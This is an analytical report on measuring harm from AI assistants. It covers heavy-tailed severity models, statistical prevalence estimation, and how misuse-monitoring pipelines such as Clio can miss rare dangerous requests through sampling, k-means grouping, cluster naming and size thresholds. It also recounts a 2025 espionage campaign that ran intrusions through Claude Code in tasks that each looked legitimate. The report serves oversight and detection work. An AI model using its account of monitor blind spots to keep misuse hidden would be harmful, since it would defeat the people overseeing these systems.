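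Business losses seem to have similar tails. According to Chen and Wang, six of Moscadelli's eight tail indices were below 1, but only two significantly so. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that financial losses from cyber incidents between 2008 and 2020 also generally had infinite-mean distributions in every business sector.

Chen and Wang also list fraud within firms, with an index of 0.65, and cost overruns in information technology projects, whose index can be 1 or less. They chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models matter, so the list isn't a fair sample of all harms.

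### A lognormal distribution may fit as well

A power law is a distribution whose tail behaves like a Pareto distribution. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the chance of exceeding each value falls in a straight line. Other distributions can look almost as straight, but many researchers have taken a roughly straight line as proof of a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) recommend testing whether the data could plausibly have come from the fitted power law, then checking whether another distribution makes the data more probable. The usual alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve and the mean is always finite.

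The lognormal often does well in these comparisons. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) tested the number of connections per node in many networks, and the lognormal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases. Among harms, Clauset and colleagues could reject the lognormal for terrorist attacks. But for the 72 epidemics, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) found that the two fits were very close, with the power law giving a higher probability to the most extreme events. Its power law started at about 33,000 deaths and had an index of 0.34, so the choice of threshold also matters greatly.

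Lognormal and Pareto distributions of harm can both lead a safety team to prioritize finding the worst 1% of cases. In a lognormal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of cases are within a factor of 10 of the median, and the worst 1% account for 49% of the harm. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.18, the worst 1% account for 50%.

The two distributions diverge further out in the tail, where the worst one in a million cases account for 0.7% of the harm under this lognormal and 12% under the Pareto. The choice of distribution therefore matters most for a request like the one for a mass-casualty weapon in the five-cluster example, because the analyst has no comparable cases and depends entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

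### Harm has an upper limit

No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean number of deaths is finite even if the fitted index is below 1. Chen and Wang accept this but still defend infinite-mean models, because such models often fit the observed data better and because a mean calculated with a cap can vary with the cap. For example, a Pareto distribution of severities with an index of 0.7, a minimum of 1 and a cap of one million has a mean of 145. Raising the cap to 100 million raises the mean to 584, although samples of a few hundred cases from the two distributions would usually look the same.

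Cirillo and Taleb have a method for estimating the mean under a cap. They set the cap H to the world population and the lower limit L to the smallest conflict they want to count, and then transform each death toll Y into

$$\varphi(Y)=L-H\ln\!\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

This transformation barely changes values far below the upper bound H, but it moves H itself to infinity. Fitting an unbounded distribution to the transformed values and converting it back to the original scale then gives a finite mean, called the shadow mean.

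For wars with more than 145,000 deaths, with death tolls scaled up to today's population, the shadow mean was 36.9 million and the ordinary average was 17.7 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.9 times the average. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean was 20.1 million and the average was 13.9 million. Raising the population cap for wars from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the shadow mean by only 9%, so the cap only needs to have the right order of magnitude.

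The cap makes the mean finite, but the average of past cases is still unreliable when the cap is far above any recorded case. The worst war in the data killed about 73 million people, roughly one hundredth of the cap.

### Which AI harms could have heavy tails

For many AI harms, the worst case is not much worse than the ordinary one. A wrong answer can waste a student's afternoon, but not much more. Bad advice about a medicine dose usually endangers only the person who takes it, so one case causes at most one death. Unlike epidemics, car accidents, heart attacks and falls from ladders are treated by Cirillo and Taleb as thin-tailed. For harms like these, a few hundred cases give a decent estimate of the mean severity, and a team that treated every cluster as a possible catastrophe would waste much of its time.

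Heavy tails are more likely when harm can spread. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that the death toll of an epidemic can have an infinite mean even though its growth rate is thin-tailed. Suppose an outbreak starts with L victims and grows at rate r for a time T, so that it reaches X = L e^(rT). If the growth rate is exponentially distributed, with P(r > y) = e^(−λy), then

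$$P(X>x)=P\!\left(r>\frac{\ln(x/L)}{T}\right)=\left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{\lambda/T}$$

This is a Pareto distribution with an index of λ/T, so the longer the outbreak grows unchecked, the lower the index. The same mathematics could apply to a computer worm or a false rumour that an assistant helped someone write, so it is risky to judge a malware cluster by its ordinary cases.

A fault shared by many users can also make the total harm heavy-tailed, even when each loss is small. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) describes events that hit many companies at once as the true tail risk for cyber insurers, a greater risk than even the largest losses at single firms. An assistant with millions of users has a similar weakness because a faulty update reaches all of them.

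*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) shows that adding customers doesn't remove the risk of a bad update. Suppose the average loss per user is 1 in a normal year and 100 in a year with a bad update, which has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is 1.99 per user, but in 99 years out of 100 the actual loss will be about 1 per user, whether the company has a thousand users or a billion.

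### No fitted tail index for AI incidents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a severity distribution with a fitted tail index for harm from AI incidents. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) come closest in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. They analysed 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each one from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1, while 10 are rated 5.

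Those ratings put the incidents in order but don't measure how much worse a 5 is than a 1, so they can't show whether the tail is thin or extremely heavy. If severity equals the rating, the ten worst incidents have a combined severity of 50, against 1,166 for the mildest group. If each step on the scale multiplies severity by ten, the ten worst have a combined severity of 100,000, and the mildest group's total is still 1,166.

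The paper's concentration scores measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the rating levels, so they don't fill this gap. A category can score highly because nearly all its incidents have the same low rating. Environmental harm has the highest concentration score even though its direct severity ratings are the lowest of the ten types. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't by itself mean greater severity.

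Other datasets have different problems. *RiskNet* (2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fits a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident. That number measures attention, not harm, and a fatal accident can get less coverage than an embarrassing chatbot reply. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of autonomous vehicle incidents were rated negligible or minor and only three substantial, which is far too few to fit a tail.

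*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) studied the severity of factual errors, which are far more common. Wang asked 21 open-weight language models 10,000 questions each and had other models score every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions, but DeepSeek had a heavier tail of severe errors. Its number of errors fell more slowly with each extra point of severity, with a slope of 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 1.12 for Ministral.

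Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal gave the best fit for any of the models. But the scale stops at 4, so it can't show how the tail behaves far out, as Wang acknowledges. It also measures how wrong an answer is, not what happened to the person who relied on it. If each point meant ten times as much harm, DeepSeek's slope would correspond to a tail index of 0.66, and the mean would be infinite without a cap. If each point only doubled the harm, the index would be 2.2. The study also gives a reason not to extrapolate from mild cases, since projections from errors on easy questions underestimated the number of severe errors on hard ones for 17 of the 21 models.

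Insurers face the same shortage of data. Xu and colleagues have to assume severities from scenarios because, they note, AI agents have no completed claim histories yet. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds too little historical data on AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses are correlated, and suggests using data on cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents instead.

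*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a general version of this. An analyst borrows a loss distribution from a similar activity that doesn't involve AI and adds a small chance of a loss from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both that chance and the weight of the tail until there are enough real cases to correct their choices.

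Whether a borrowed index is reasonable depends on why the original tail is heavy. Maillart and Sornette explain their index of 0.7 by saying that organisations differ greatly in size and that the largest possible breach grows with the size of the organisation. That explanation could also apply to an AI agent that leaks a company's customer records, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one person at a time.

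The choice can easily change a ranking. Suppose an analyst knows only that the median harmful case in a cluster has a severity of 10. If severities follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, the mean severity is 14. With an index of 1.5 it is 19, and with 1.1 it is 59. With an index of 0.7 and severity capped at a million times that of the smallest case, the mean is about 540. Raising the cap a hundredfold increases the mean to about 2,200.

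## How clustering hides rare, dangerous requests

If a few cases account for most of the harm, an analyst has to find them, and clustering systems such as Clio are poorly suited to that. Clio can lose a rare request when it samples conversations, when it groups and names them, or when it deletes small groups. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", and give a single instance of extreme misuse as an example of what it would miss.

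### Sampling and summarizing

Suppose people make a certain dangerous request once in every million conversations, and an analyst samples one million at random, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their list of top uses. The chance that the sample contains no such request is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 37\%$$

There is another 37% chance that it contains exactly one, and a 26% chance that it contains two or more. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would receive about 100 of these requests daily, and the analyst could easily miss all of them.

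Increasing the sample to five million conversations would reduce the chance of missing the request altogether to below 1%, and the run would cost only around $2,400. But a larger sample can't recover conversations that the company leaves out. The published Clio results exclude business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the programming interface.

Sampling by reply can also cut off the end of a conversation. When Tamkin and colleagues sampled this way, they kept the latest sampled reply from each conversation and gave Clio the transcript only up to that point. If a user makes a dangerous request just before the last of 20 replies, and the sample includes just one of those replies, picked at random, Clio has a 1 in 20 chance of receiving the request.

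The summaries seem to lose less information. Reviewers checked 200 of them and found 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests in those cases, so this step is slightly biased towards finding danger.

### Grouping

K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even one that resembles nothing else in the sample. A small group gets its own centre only if that lowers the total squared distance more than placing the centre elsewhere would.

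A cluster might contain 10,000 chemistry questions and five requests for help with a nerve agent, with each of the five at a squared distance of 1 from the cluster's centre. Giving the five their own centre would lower the total squared distance by at most about 5. Using the extra centre to split the chemistry questions in two might lower their average squared distance from 0.50 to 0.48, which would lower the total by 200. Splitting the chemistry questions therefore gives the lower total, but it leaves the nerve agent requests among them. A separate centre for those requests would lower the total by as much only if there were about 200 of them.

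K-means doesn't always find the best grouping, and one of its starting points could fall on one of the five requests by chance. Still, Tamkin and colleagues list "rare, outlier topics" among the cases that Clio may group badly.

*LeakSealer* (2025) describes a tool for analysing chatbot logs that reports outliers separately, each with its own count and keywords. This would keep the nerve agent requests out of the chemistry cluster if the tool recognized them as outliers, but someone would then have to read through all the harmless outliers too. The tool also describes each cluster from a single representative conversation, so a dangerous request inside a cluster is even harder to see than in Clio.

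### Naming

Clio names a large cluster using 50 random summaries from it. If 1% of the cluster is dangerous, there is about a 61% chance (0.99^50) that none of those summaries describes a dangerous request.

A dangerous summary among the 50 shown to the model will probably not affect the cluster's name, because the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. The table therefore also gives the chance that at most two of the 50 are dangerous.

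| Dangerous share of the cluster | Chance of none in 50 | Chance of two or fewer in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% |
| 5% | 8% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 11% |

Even if 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations in a cluster are dangerous, a model that follows its instructions could still give the cluster an innocent name 99% of the time.

A name like "Answer chemistry questions" would also pass Anthropic's quality check, because it is accurate for a cluster in which 99% of the conversations are chemistry questions. Reviewers judged the names of 99% of ordinary clusters accurate, but they read only about 32 conversations per cluster on average. If 1% of a cluster's conversations were dangerous, they would have seen none of those about 72% of the time. For clusters built from conversations that safety systems had already flagged, 96% of the names were accurate, and the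 inaccurate ones usually described the type of harm too generally.

### Thresholds and the hierarchy

The aggregation threshold, the minimum number of conversations and accounts a cluster needs, limits how much a larger k (the number of clusters) can help. A larger k produces smaller clusters, which leave less room for a dangerous minority to be hidden, but smaller clusters are also more likely to fall below the threshold.

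Suppose the sample contains ten nerve agent requests and Clio deletes any cluster with fewer than 25 conversations. If k, the number of clusters, is small, the ten requests share a cluster with perhaps 990 chemistry questions, and the cluster's name is about chemistry. If k is large enough, they form their own cluster, which Clio deletes. They can appear under a suitable name only if enough similar requests, perhaps about other chemical weapons, bring the cluster up to 25 conversations.

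Clio would also delete a cluster of 500 conversations that all came from one person. Another step removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues warn that their privacy measures may hide important clusters, including some about public figures or organisations. A cluster of threats against one politician could plausibly be removed this way.

The hierarchy can't recover anything lost in earlier steps, because the model that builds it works from the names and descriptions of the clusters below. It must also put every cluster under some heading, even if none fits well. Its instructions slightly favour headings that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps keep an openly harmful cluster visible but doesn't reveal ten dangerous requests inside a chemistry cluster.

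### Why 94% accuracy doesn't apply to rare topics

Clio did well in accuracy tests, which could suggest that it loses very little. In the ordinary test, it put 94% of artificial conversations in the right category. Tamkin and colleagues also tested it on 19,488 conversations about concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs or performing dangerous medical procedures at home. Clio put 84% of these in the right one of 18 categories.

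Part of the drop probably comes from Claude's reluctance to deal with such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations less realistic. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Given these problems, 84% is a decent score, but neither test included a rare topic.

Clio first formed clusters and then assigned each whole cluster to one of the given categories. Each category had about 1,000 conversations, enough to fill several clusters. A category with ten conversations might have no cluster of its own, and its conversations would then be assigned to the category of the majority in their clusters. In a test with a million conversations, ten of them about nerve agents, misclassifying all ten would lower the overall accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points.

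Errors on ordinary conversations also matter more when the topic is rare. If Clio misplaced 6% of a million ordinary conversations, 60,000 would be in the wrong category. If one in a thousand of those ended up under nerve agents, that category would contain 60 ordinary conversations and at most ten that were actually about nerve agents.

A more useful test would be to plant ten dangerous conversations among a million ordinary ones, run the whole pipeline, and check whether any cluster name reveals them. Repeating it with 30, 100 and 300 planted conversations would show how common a topic has to be before Clio finds it. Tamkin and colleagues report no such test.

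### The abuse that Clio found

Clio has found real abuse, but the three cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe all involved heavy traffic. One was the network of accounts that requested search-engine keywords. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Counting similar requests is a good way to find such users, but these cases are little evidence that Clio would find a single request for a weapon.

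Tamkin and colleagues also caution that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. So if no cluster concerns weapons, an analyst shouldn't enter a zero for weapons in a harm ranking.

Anthropic's safety staff can see more than readers of its published lists. In safety runs, Clio doesn't apply the aggregation thresholds or remove clusters with private information, and a small number of authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts. A cluster of ten nerve agent requests would therefore stay in the results. Unless staff first narrowed the sample to a suspicious subject, though, the ten requests inside the chemistry cluster would still be hard to find, because Clio groups conversations and names clusters the same way in these runs.

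Anthropic also has classifiers that examine conversations one at a time, so it doesn't depend on clusters to catch a single dangerous request. But the classifiers have gaps too, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of fictional role-play with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues found this gap by comparing the classifiers' flags with Clio's concern scores across clusters. Clustering can therefore help improve the classifiers, even if it can't find single dangerous requests itself. The comparison works only for kinds of misuse common enough to form a cluster.

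### What privacy costs

Anthropic withholds clusters below the thresholds to protect users. A cluster of five conversations about anxiety medication comes from at most five people, and a careless summary could identify one of them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often such leaks happen and what is lost by preventing them.

Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in about 60% of them. K-means sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted strings. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of those 52 summaries (96%) leaked at least one string. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to remove anything that looked like contact details. This eliminated the leaks, but it also reduced the number of visible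 clusters from 54 to 32.

Hiding 22 clusters, 41% of the total, removed only about 7% of the planted strings, reducing their number from 1,835 to 1,699. Since Mehta planted the strings at random, the hidden clusters probably held about 7% of the conversations too, or roughly ten each. A threshold can therefore hide much of the variety in a dataset while hiding little of the traffic. There were more than twice as many clusters as topics, so some of the hidden clusters may have been fragments of topics still visible in other clusters.

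The experiment exaggerates the trade-off in one respect. Mehta applied the threshold and removed contact details at the same time, so we can't tell from the results whether the threshold was necessary. The experiment also used a worst case, summaries that quote users, whereas Clio's instructions forbid identifying details. But a minimum cluster size gives some protection against identifying phrases that a search for email addresses would miss, such as "the developer from Palo Alto who posted about their startup".

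#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of these precautions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, here one conversation. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

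$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one conversation hardly changes the chance of any output. Someone who reads the output therefore can't tell with any confidence whether a particular conversation was in the data.

The same guarantee prevents the procedure from reporting a unique request. Suppose the output could mention a nerve agent only if someone had asked about one. Without that conversation, the probability of such an output is zero, so with it the probability is at most δ, which analysts usually set very low. Applying the inequality once for each of m such requests gives an upper limit of

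$$\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(m-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

Under differential privacy with an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the chance that the output mentions a topic is at most about 1 in 12,000 if five requests involve it and 1.3% if ten do. These limits follow from the definition of differential privacy, so no algorithm that satisfies it can exceed them.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private counterpart to Clio, built at Google. The system finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, adds random noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. In each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords for each of several conversations from a list of around 200. The system also adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary using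 only the most frequent keywords. A rare topic therefore appears in a summary only if its cluster is large enough and the list contains a suitable keyword.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many topics in the non-private summaries also appeared in the private ones. A lower ε means stronger privacy.

| Privacy | ε for clustering | Topic coverage |
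|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low | 10 | 0.723 |
| Low | 8 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.271 |
| High | 2 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Rare types are very likely among them. Some of the loss comes from the clustering algorithm they used, which placed many centres far from any data, so a better one might lose less.

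Language models that compared the two kinds of summary still preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. This is compatible with the loss of topics, because the models judged summaries for randomly chosen conversations, most of which would have been about common subjects. The preference also doesn't show that the private summaries were good, since both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately.

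Google has since applied Urania to real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) uses Urania to study image generation and cites as an advantage that it doesn't rely on a language model to remove private details perfectly. According to *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer private method, most earlier work that discovers categories from data also releases only the categories that pass a private selection step.

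Urania's privacy guarantee covers single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to extend it to everything one user has written. Extending it would protect users' privacy better, but it would also make prolonged misuse harder to see. A thousand nerve agent requests from the same account would then be subject to the same limit on visibility as a single request is now.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

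Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which very few people could have done a great deal of harm. A single group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used the coding tool Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The report doesn't say how many accounts the group used.

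Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", without giving much detail or mentioning clustering. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them and notified the affected organisations. Anthropic afterwards improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

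The group was a tiny fraction of Claude's users, but its requests were frequent. At peak activity, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, according to Anthropic. The company had first reported thousands per second, then corrected the figure the next day. Each task looked legitimate on its own.

We can only infer which clusters these requests would have fallen into. If the sample covered Claude Code, a grouping by topic would probably have put most of them with ordinary programming and security testing, since Tamkin and colleagues had earlier found several clusters of harmless programming questions related to security. If the group accounted for 0.5% of such a cluster, a sample of 50 summaries would include none of its requests 78% of the time, and any that were included would look routine. The cluster's share might have risen slightly, but an analyst couldn't have told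 whether the extra requests came from one group of spies or from thousands of security engineers. Counting requests per account could have shown the difference.

Anthropic's later work on cyber misuse also relies on other methods. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cyber rules. It had found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the same team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

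WDBO, an American radio station, quotes Anthropic as saying that the misuse cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel ones it has identified and "aren't typical misuse." The cases show that serious misuse occurs, but dividing their number by Claude's traffic wouldn't give its rate, because Anthropic selected them and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

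## Estimating how often severe cases occur

An analyst who can name a harm in advance can look for it in individual conversations and estimate its prevalence, even if it doesn't form a cluster. The analyst defines the harm, chooses the unit to count, and runs a screening classifier over a random sample of traffic. Reviewers then read some of the conversations, and the analyst uses their verdicts to correct the classifier's count and calculate an uncertainty interval for the corrected count.

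Analysts need a definition that settles borderline cases before they start counting. A student's questions about a novel could count as "conversations about suicide" but not as "explicit signs that the user is planning suicide." Even with a clear definition, reviewers will still disagree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging answers rather than users, but analysts should expect errors in any human judgments.

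The sample should come from all traffic, because reports from users and families miss too many cases. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who died by suicide after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Her parents learned of the conversations months later, when a friend looked through her laptop.

### When a sample contains no cases

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen conversations and find no case. If the true rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−nr). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is the one for which

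$$e^{-nr}=0.05,\qquad r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers read a million conversations and find no case, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 300 cases a day. To lower the limit to one case a day, the reviewers would have to read 300 million conversations, or three days of traffic, without finding a case.

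The rule assumes that reviewers recognize every case. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 6 per million. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. A million conversations might come from 100,000 people with ten each, and someone in a crisis might mention it in all ten. The sample then has only 100,000 independent chances to contain a case, so the limit is 30 per million.

Because the true rate may be zero, the analyst should enter a range that starts at zero instead of using the limit as an estimate. Drug regulators also use the rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make side effects that never occurred in a trial seem more frequent than they are. The same could happen in a harm ranking. If a team searched 1,000 conversations for one harm and a million for another, and found neither, the limits would be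 3,000 and 3 per million. The first harm would rank far higher only because the team had searched fewer conversations for it.

### Correcting for screening errors

People can't read a million conversations, so a screening classifier usually reads them first. Its sensitivity is the fraction of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of other conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose the true prevalence is 1 in 10,000, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99.9%. In a million conversations, we would expect about these numbers:

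| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but harmless conversations outnumber real cases 10,000 to one. As a result, only about 8% of the flags are correct, and the raw rate of 1,090 per million is eleven times the true rate.

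The usual remedy is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. If θ is the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the flagged fraction R is

$$R=Se\,\theta+(1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the real cases that the classifier catches, and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

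$$\theta=\frac{R+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example this is (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct.

The correction works here because we know the specificity exactly. If we believed it was 99.95%, we would expect 500 false alarms instead of 1,000, attribute the other 590 flags to real cases, and estimate a prevalence of 6.6 in 10,000, more than six times too high. If we believed it was 99.85%, we would expect 1,500 false alarms, more than the total number of flags, and our estimate would be negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that the estimator often produces negative values. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. Believing it was 80% instead of 90% would make the estimate only about an eighth too high.

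#### How well must we know the specificity?

Analysts estimate both error rates from a validation set, a group of conversations for which they already have trustworthy verdicts. If the set has m real cases and r other conversations, and the main sample has n conversations, the variance of the corrected estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{R(1-R)}{n}+\frac{Se(1-Se)\,\theta^2}{m}+\frac{Sp(1-Sp)(1-\theta)^2}{r}\right]$$

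For a rare harm, θ² is so small that the middle term hardly matters, and the last term usually dominates. With 10,000 harmless conversations in the validation set, the standard error in our example is about 3.5 in 10,000, more than three times the prevalence itself. Reducing it to half the prevalence would take about 1.1 million harmless conversations. Even if the analyst knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would be about 0.37 in 10,000, because the main sample has only a million conversations.

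Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The validation data included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive, so the estimated specificity was 96.9%. Correcting for test error lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the corrected estimate's variance comes from having so few uninfected people in the validation data.

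An interval of two standard errors on each side of the estimate would run from below zero to nearly 10%. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, such intervals are known to perform poorly. An alternative is the bootstrap, which involves resampling both datasets many times, repeating the correction each time and reporting the spread of the results.

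The same correction can be used when a language model does the labelling, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes for models that grade other models' answers. But a model's error rates depend on the text it labels. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Its Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler found that correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers can make the worse model look better. A safety team that compares crisis rates before and after a model update could make the same mistake, so it should measure the classifier's errors again after the update.

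Fiedler recommends checking that Se + Sp − 1 is large enough before trusting a corrected estimate. This check isn't sufficient for rare harms, since the value is 0.899 in our example and the estimate is still fragile. It is more useful to compare the false alarm rate with the measured prevalence. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) apply the correction at Pinterest once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In our example, the false alarm rate is about nine tenths of the measured prevalence.

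### Reviewing suspicious conversations more often

Having people check the flags is often easier. If reviewers read all 1,090 flagged conversations, they find the 90 real cases, and the analyst no longer needs to know the specificity. The ten cases the classifier missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the 998,910 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the ten.

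Most classifiers produce a score rather than a plain yes or no, which allows stratified sampling. The analyst divides the conversations into groups by score, reviews a larger fraction of the high-scoring groups, and weights each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. A case that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten cases, because on average nine similar ones went unread. The estimated number of cases is

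$$\hat T=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{reviewed}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where y is 1 for a real case and 0 otherwise, and π is the conversation's chance of selection. This is correct on average even if the scores are poor, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection.

Suppose a million conversations contain 100 real cases and the team can afford 2,000 reviews.

| Score | Conversations | Real cases | Reviews | Weight | Cases found on average | Estimated cases |
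|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 80 | 500 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Low | 989,000 | 0 | 500 | 1,978 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers find about 42 cases, and the weighted total is typically within 16 of the true 100. If they read 2,000 conversations at random instead, they would find no cases 82% of the time, and finding one would give an estimate of 500. They would need to read about 280,000 random conversations to get an estimate as precise as the weighted one. Without the weights, 42 cases in 2,000 reviews would give a rate of 2.1%, which is 210 times the true prevalence.

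The example assumes that no real case has a low score, which the team wouldn't know in practice. If they reviewed 500 low-scoring conversations and found no cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or about 5,900 cases among the 989,000. Stratified sampling therefore gives a much better estimate of the cases the classifier can recognize, but does little to lower the upper bound on the number it misses. Bringing that bound below 100 would require reviewing about 30,000 low-scoring conversations and finding no cases.

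Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method every day to estimate what fraction of views go to images and videos that break its rules. Dobi and colleagues select each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. They add a small constant to the score so that every item can be selected. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the fraction of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8.

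In a simulation, it also made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights. Making the scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed correct on average. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling, which makes larger samples practical but brings back the problem of false alarms.

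Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

### OpenAI's figures on distress and emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation in ChatGPT. It gave the user figures only as percentages of people active in a given week, so the table applies them to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

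| What OpenAI counted | Users per week | People, at 900 million users | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide: explicit indicators of potential planning or intent (users), explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 0.03% |

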